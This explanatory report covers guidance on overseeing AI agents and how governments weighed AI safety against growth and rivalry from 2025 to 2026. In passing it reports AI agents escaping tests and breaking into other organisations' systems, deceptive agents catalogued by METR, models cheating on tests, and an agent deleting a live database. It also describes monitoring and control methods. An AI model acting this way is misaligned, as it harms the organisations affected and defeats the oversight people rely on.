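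To make requests easier to judge, IMDA also recommends giving a short explanation instead of pages of logs, and sometimes letting the person edit the agent's plan rather than only accept or reject it. For a refund, the screen could show the customer's photograph of the kettle next to the order and the relevant line of the policy. The agent's own summary would be less useful because it would repeat any mistake the agent had made.

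IMDA also wants organisations to train reviewers and audit whether their oversight still works. One method comes from airport security, where software inserts fake images of weapons into X-ray scans to keep screeners alert and measure how many they catch. An employee who reviews 20 refunds a day from an agent that is right 99% of the time would see a real mistake about once every five working days. If the shop planted one false claim a day, about one case in 18 would contain a mistake instead of one in 100. After 50 days, the shop would know whether the employee catches nearly all of the planted mistakes or only half.

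IMDA and the agencies both recommend automated monitoring, including by other agents, which can catch some of what people miss. A fixed limit on payments is more dependable because it applies every time, though it can't judge whether a claim is honest. The shop should therefore use limits wherever a rule can be stated as a number and have its employees focus on the rest.

### Whether the guidance reduces harm

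Neither the first version of Singapore's framework nor the six agencies' guidance compares organisations that followed its advice with those that didn't. IMDA relies largely on existing industry practice, and the agencies on invented scenarios and established security principles. All of this guidance is less than a year old. A fall in harm would also be hard to detect without reliable counts of how many agents are in use and how often they fail.

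Some individual controls have better evidence behind them. Anthropic says isolation would have prevented its four break-ins, and METR says routine monitoring could have caught the deceptive agents it catalogued. Both judgements were made after the event, but they are credible because the mechanisms are simple.

Instructions are less dependable. They greatly reduced cheating in Kouremetis's tests, but a few models cheated more when given them. The October advice to state an agent's scope clearly is therefore likely to help with most models and fail with some.

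Guidance only helps if organisations follow it, and nobody has published figures on how many do. The principle of least privilege, which limits a system to the access it needs, was decades old when Replit's agent deleted a live database that it didn't need permission to delete. Researchers could test the controls more directly by attacking the same agent with and without each one and comparing the damage. That would show which controls reduce the damage enough to justify using them, but not whether busy organisations would keep them switched on.

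## How safety has competed with growth and national rivalry since 2025

Governments kept their advice on agents voluntary partly because they wanted companies to adopt agents quickly. Nearly every government says it wants AI to be safe, so the priority they give safety is better judged by what they did when it conflicted with economic growth or with staying ahead of a rival. By that measure, governments gave safety less priority in 2025, most of all in Washington, and restored some of that priority in the autumn of 2026.

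### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments have held four large summits on AI since 2023 and chose a new title for each.

| Summit | Title | Who signed | Main commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Work together to understand the risks of frontier models |
| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Ten countries and the EU (leaders' declaration); 16 companies (separate pledge) | Companies to publish safety frameworks and set limits on acceptable risk |
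| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | About 60 countries, including China but not the US or Britain | Make AI inclusive, ethical and sustainable |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | Nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the US, Britain and China | Voluntary projects to spread access to AI and its benefits |

At the Seoul summit, leaders called for AI that was "safe, innovative and inclusive", so the agenda had begun to widen beyond safety eight months before Donald Trump returned to office. But sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu, also made the most demanding promise of the summit series there. They undertook to decide in advance what level of risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Each company set its own level, and no government could penalise one that broke the promise.

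At the Paris summit, the hosts talked mostly about investment. President Macron announced €109 billion of mainly private money for AI in France, and JD Vance, the American vice president, told the delegates that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026) treats the American and British refusals to sign the summit declaration as evidence that approaches to governance were diverging, but the two governments had different objections. Vance warned against excessive regulation, whereas the British government complained that the declaration lacked practical detail on global governance and did too little about national security. Britain's refusal is therefore weak evidence that it had lost interest in dangerous AI.

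The United States did sign the New Delhi declaration, which required little of its signatories. India wanted to discuss jobs, languages and access for poorer countries, and the new company pledges covered sharing data on how people use AI and testing models in more languages. A country with hardly any data centres may reasonably worry more about being left out than about what a Californian laboratory is building. More governments of that kind joined each time the summits expanded, and declarations are rarely binding when ninety governments have to agree on the text.

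Speakers in New Delhi discussed agents mainly as a business opportunity. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI in Focus Opportunities Risks and Governance* (2026) records a session organised by an American technology trade association, with speakers from companies including Google, Mastercard and Salesforce. As might be expected from these companies, they agreed that voluntary standards were better than prescriptive regulation. They also discussed dangers. Prith Banerjee of the chip-design company Synopsys warned that an attacker who took over a self-driving car could use it as a weapon, and Mastercard described checks on an agent's identity and on whether the customer had wanted the purchase.

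### The American reversal

On the day he took office in January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers to report on their most powerful models. Three days later he signed another order to remove regulatory barriers and strengthen American dominance in AI. In July the White House issued an AI Action Plan and three orders on data centres, exports and government purchasing.

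The plan still called for government tests of whether frontier models could threaten national security, and for safety research into how models work and how to control them. The administration evidently accepted safety research that helped the military or made products more reliable, but objected to requirements that might slow American companies down.

Officials were open about the move away from safety when they renamed the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Austin Mayron, acting director of the renamed center, told the New Delhi session that the change "signaled a shift away from safety principles, more towards standards and innovation". According to Digital Watch, he also described the center as industry's "front door" to the American government.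 The center still evaluates models with the leading laboratories before release, but the change altered whom its testers were supposed to help.

Republicans in Congress then tried to impose a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, but the Senate struck it from a spending bill in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. In December Trump tried to curb state AI laws by executive order. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. The order's stated aim was a "minimally burdensome" national framework.

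A fair argument for one national law is that a start-up selling an agent across the country cannot follow fifty sets of rules as easily as a large company can. But Congress had not passed such a law, so a successful challenge to the state laws would have left a gap. Trump's executive order alone could not overturn them, because a president can't repeal a state's law. California's law on frontier models took effect three weeks after he signed the order. New York's governor signed the final version of that state's law in March 2026, and the governor of Illinois signed another in July.

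### Growth in London and Brussels

Three days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute and announced a partnership with Anthropic to explore the use of AI in public services. The technology secretary also argued for speed that year in a speech to the City of London, *Peter Kyle's Mansion House speech* (Kyle, 2025). He told of Soviet officials who ordered engineers to copy an American microchip exactly and fell further behind, because central control could not match the pace of American entrepreneurs. He concluded that "the UK must think like the US, not act like the USSR".

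The story is a good argument against officials designing chips, but it is less useful on safety testing, since a government can test a product without telling anyone how to build it. Still, the speech matched the attitude of Keir Starmer's government. An opinion piece in Computer Weekly quotes the government's AI strategy as saying that "blockers" had been allowed to control public debate and obstruct growth.

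The EU came under pressure over its AI rules from European industry as well as from Washington. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, had told the EU in 2024 that its digital rules were holding back European companies, and in 2025 he proposed pausing the AI Act's next stage. That July, the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year delay. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be "no stop the clock", but in November the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would delay the rules for high-risk AI systems.

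The official reason, late technical standards, was a real problem. A company that makes hiring software, for example, would have had to comply before the standards were ready. But late standards explain only why companies needed more time. The Commission also presented the Omnibus as a way to cut costs and make Europe more competitive, and the American government had been attacking European digital rules all year. No document shows how much each reason mattered. Digital rights campaigners thought competitiveness had come first, and called the wider package a historic rollback of protections.

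EU lawmakers delayed the rules for AI in hiring, schools and policing, but the Commission's power to enforce the rules for the most capable models took effect on schedule in August 2026. The EU therefore postponed protections against discrimination and other familiar harms but kept its measures against large-scale ones, so the delay did not amount to abandoning AI safety.

### Why governments want their own AI

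AI sovereignty now competes with safety as a government goal. Stanford HAI defines it as a state's capacity to decide for itself how AI is developed, used and governed. Governments pursue it by building computing centres, keeping data inside their borders, training national models and trying to stop their best researchers from leaving.

Europe and Central Asia had 3 state-backed AI supercomputing clusters in 2018 and 44 in 2025. China had 85, North America 41, and Latin America and the Caribbean 8. These counts include clusters that governments share with private companies and do not account for differences in size. Control over data follows a different regional pattern. By 2024, governments in East Asia and the Pacific had adopted 77 measures that require some data to stay in the country, and governments in sub-Saharan Africa had adopted 71, compared with 3 in North America.

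Fear of depending on American AI grew in 2026. In *Andy Burnham's AI Question*, Manthorpe describes a "major panic" among AI thinkers outside the United States after the Trump administration cut off access to Fable, one of Anthropic's models. A hospital or tax office whose agents ran on Fable would have had to replace it at short notice. After that, a finance minister will probably find it easier to justify a national data centre than a larger team of safety testers.

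Sovereignty can help safety, because a government with its own computers and specialists can test models without asking a company for help. But if twenty countries each finance a leading developer, safety agencies will have twenty developers to supervise, and each country will hesitate to restrain its own. France's support for Mistral made it reluctant to restrain developers through the AI Act in 2023. Many sovereign projects also still depend on foreign companies. Stanford HAI gives the example of Stargate, the American company OpenAI's data centre programme, which has partnerships with governments from Norway to India.

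### Washington after the break-ins

By September 2026, it was public knowledge that AI agents had escaped tests that summer and entered other organisations' systems. Nextgov, which covers government technology, reported that month that some of the incidents involved the US federal government, with OpenAI agents accessing Census Bureau and SEC data and trying to hack an Education Department website. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman backed the idea.

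*Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026) reports that President Trump blamed "negative forces" for warnings about AI and said that "whoever wins AI wins", although he accepted that some regulation might be needed. Two weeks later, after a summit with President Xi Jinping of China, he said the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". In Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), he likens fears of AI to global warming, which he also considers a hoax, and says that a country in the lead should not open its technology to its rival.

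On 29 September the White House announced an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal documents. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. At the same time, the White House announced the Frontier Responsibility Joint Commitment, a voluntary safety agreement. *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and Nvidia. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact* (2026) notes that Trump backed more data centres on the same occasion.

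Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that Vice President Vance, who in Paris had dismissed hand-wringing about AI safety, praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The federal government had moved from discouraging talk of safety to asking companies for safety promises, though the companies had made similar promises in Seoul more than two years earlier.

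The voluntary practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October are the most direct federal response to the break-ins. Senators have since been drafting liability bills, but Congress has not passed a binding law on frontier models.

Trump then softened his position on China. The September summit had led to an agreement to set up a formal dialogue on AI. On 20 November, eight weeks after refusing to co-operate with China, Trump said he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". The two had met again in Shenzhen the day before. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) adds that the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said both sides wanted humans to stay involved in military decisions. China's short record of the meeting gives little more detail. Nobody has published the text of a guardrail, so for now the agreement is a statement of intent by Trump.

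### Beijing's warning

Chinese official publications had begun to discuss superintelligence before the break-ins. In January 2026 the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, printed *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (Peng and Zeng, 2026), a conversation about why the world was paying attention to superintelligence. Zeng Yi heads a Beijing institute for AI safety and governance.

On 16 November, Qiushi, the party's journal of theory and a more authoritative outlet, used much stronger language in an essay on the danger of an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI rapidly improves itself. The essay warned that such AI might pursue aims people never wanted and could threaten humanity's existence, jacquesthibs reports. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, said no Chinese outlet of such standing had used stronger words about existential risk. But jacquesthibs cautions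 that some readers may see the essay as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy. The essay also does not call for slowing down.

Chinese plans for legislation are less dramatic. The news site ifeng reported in early November that China's economic planning agency had promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. China has had an AI law on its agenda since 2023, so the promise may mean little until a draft appears. Chinese developers are meanwhile pursuing self-improving AI, which Qiushi warned about. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improving AI "a very plain idea".

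The Chinese warnings are relevant to the American argument about rivalry. An American slowdown would give up an advantage and reduce the danger only a little if China would race ahead regardless. But if Chinese leaders also fear losing control, the two countries could agree to a joint limit, provided each can check that the other is keeping to it. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* (2026) cites analysts who warn that the race could drive humanity "off a cliff". Neither country has yet accepted inspections to verify such a limit.

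### The Manchester Compact

Britain changed the most sharply. Before Andy Burnham became prime minister in 2026, Manthorpe found that AI was not a priority for him or his team, who were trying to fit it into their other plans. On 30 November, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that countries had to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he commits to putting AI safety "at the top of the G20 agenda" when Britain takes over the presidency of that group of large economies in 2027.

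Burnham wants the group to agree on a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve purposes such as medicine and be kept out of criminals' hands. Burnham also set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and offered other countries the AI Security Institute's expertise.

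If governments made the guardrails binding, they would go beyond the voluntary practices that most countries now rely on, but Burnham has not said that governments would do this. He intends to seek international agreement before introducing a British AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This order makes some sense, because the leading American developers could respond to a strict British law by releasing their models elsewhere first. But it makes British legislation depend on governments that Britain can't control. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that the plan needs the support of both the United States and China.

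Burnham had received a letter from the AI Security Institute the day before. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, quotes its warning that there is "no reliable evidence" that current techniques can ensure the safety of more capable systems. The letter also contains figures on how far AI companies have handed their own research to AI:

- OpenAI's researchers each direct almost six eight-hour days of agent work for every day they work themselves, up from half a day at the start of 2026, as ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026) reports.
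- OpenAI put the value of its research agents' use in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, leaving out shares.
- Anthropic said that AI led 26% of its research and development, up from less than 1% in February.
- METR estimated that models were improving about twice as fast as a result.

Agent work per OpenAI researcher has grown roughly twelvefold in under a year. The companies supplied most of these numbers, and "led" is ambiguous. A day of agent work may also produce much less than a day of work by a good researcher. Even if these numbers greatly overstate the growth, it is too fast to dismiss.

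### The reasons leaders gave

Burnham's office gave two reasons in its announcement. The first was recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself without human direction. CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes him as saying that this "has come a lot closer in recent months". The second was a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions. Its speed and nature suggested to Burnham that the attackers had used AI tools, but investigators had not finished their work. The announcement did not mention AI agents or the summer's break-ins, even though one of them had happened at Britain's own AI Security Institute.

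Agents are still an indirect part of the prime minister's argument. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published the same day, explains that agents write and run code, repair research software and carry out experiments, while people still set priorities and judge results. The institute worries that this could make progress too fast for anyone to measure risks and test safeguards, though it also sees reasons why progress could slow. The prime minister's advisers were thus moved by agents that do research, and his case did not include agents that misspend a customer's money.

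Qiushi came closer to addressing the summer's events when it warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, but the People's Daily conversation in January shows that official interest began earlier. Trump gave rivalry with China as his reason for resisting limits, and cited no incident when he announced guardrails. The governments' technical bodies and regulators have been much more specific. The American agencies focused their October practices on agents that leave their test environments, and the European Commission has opened an investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins.

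### How much priority safety deserves

People who want lighter rules point to fixed costs. A company must spend much the same to test and document a hiring agent whether it has ten customers or ten thousand. If that costs €200,000, it takes 10% of revenue from a firm that earns €2 million a year and 0.02% from one that earns €1 billion. Large firms may welcome rules that their smaller rivals can't afford. There is evidence from data protection, where Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) found in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the EU's privacy law took effect, and that the arrival of new ones fell by half. Some of the lost apps may have misused data, which the law was meant to prevent.

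The argument is much weaker for frontier-model rules. California's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so a ten-person start-up does not have to meet them. A government persuaded by the evidence on fixed costs could lighten the rules for ordinary products and still regulate the few companies that train the most capable models.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offer a different reason for restraint in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to change how they work, which would give society time to adapt. They also argue that the best defences often lie outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, but a spam filter can check the link in the email, and a bank can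 hold the payment. They therefore recommend that governments build resilience, the ability to absorb failures and recover, and let each sector's regulator deal with AI in its field.

Britain's cyber security centre gave this view some support in November when it judged that good security practice would have stopped nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen. The letter to Burnham counts against this view. Hospitals adopt AI slowly because they have to retrain staff, change contracts and satisfy regulators. An AI company that uses agents in its own research faces few such obstacles because it develops, deploys and uses them itself. If faster research also produces much more capable models, the slow spread of AI through the rest of the economy may provide less time than Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

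Supporters of binding limits before deployment think some AI failures would be impossible to recover from. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its warnings about superintelligence, takes the most severe position. In *The Problem* (2024), MIRI's researchers predict an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone builds AI smarter than humans this decade, and say they would be moderately surprised if such AI were still two decades away. If they are right, a regulator who waits for proof would get it too late. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, adds that rules would be popular, citing polls that found support for regulation as high as 89%. That support makes a law easier to pass, but it isn't evidence that the danger is real.

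The proposal depends largely on whether anyone can measure the risk. METR's reviewers did not think that Anthropic's methods could rule out misalignment, and a licensing authority would face the same problem with every model. Supporters of limits reply that a company which can't show its model is safe shouldn't release it. Opponents can answer that no product would pass such a test, and that the authority would be banning useful models on a guess. A limit that began at release would also have come too late to stop the summer's incidents, in which models broke into other organisations' systems during testing.

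Another group thinks that talk of catastrophe draws attention from people whom AI is already hurting. openletter.earth's *Open letter to Andy Burnham* (2026) speaks for creative workers who say that AI companies took their work to train models that now compete with them. It values their industries at £124.6 billion. The complaint about priorities has some basis, since the British institute stopped working on bias, and the EU postponed its rules on AI in hiring while keeping those on frontier models.

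Warnings about AI catastrophe do not seem to distract the public from AI's immediate harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about extinction made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias or disinformation. The experiments don't show whether the same holds inside a ministry, where twenty specialists assigned to biological weapons can't spend the same week examining welfare software. To find out, researchers would need to track staff and budgets over time, but governments rarely publish these in enough detail.

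### What laws, budgets and duties indicate

The usual indicators of priority give conflicting answers.

| Government | What leaders or official outlets said in autumn 2026 | Binding safety duties for frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Trump refused to apply "brakes", then promised "joint guardrails" with China | None at federal level; three states have passed laws |
| Britain | Burnham promised to put AI safety at the top of the G20 agenda | None |
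| European Union | The Commission insisted that its model rules already cover training and testing | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports, backed by fines |
| China | A party journal warned of a threat to human survival | Assessment and filing for public services, mainly to control content |

Burnham has made the strongest promise, but Britain has no binding duties for frontier models, so it ranks last or close to last on law. The EU has the most demanding duties, and it had them before the summer's incidents.

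The number of AI laws is also an unreliable measure of how much priority governments give to safety. Stanford HAI reports that American state legislatures passed a record number of AI bills in 2025 while federal policy turned towards deregulation. Some of those laws protect people from AI, while others limit how far governments can regulate it. Montana's Right to Compute Act, for example, protects the right to use computing power from undue government restriction, but it counts towards the total just as California's safety law does.

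Budgets mix several aims, so they are less objective than they look. The latest British budget provided £500 million for testing frontier AI, for AI-based cyber defences, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the last spending review. A new school firewall may be worthwhile, but it does not make a frontier model more controllable. In the EU, the Commission announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories" in February 2025. The AI Office unit that must evaluate the models such centres might train had 36 staff in July 2026. Even at €200,000 each, a generous estimate, they would cost about €7 million a year.
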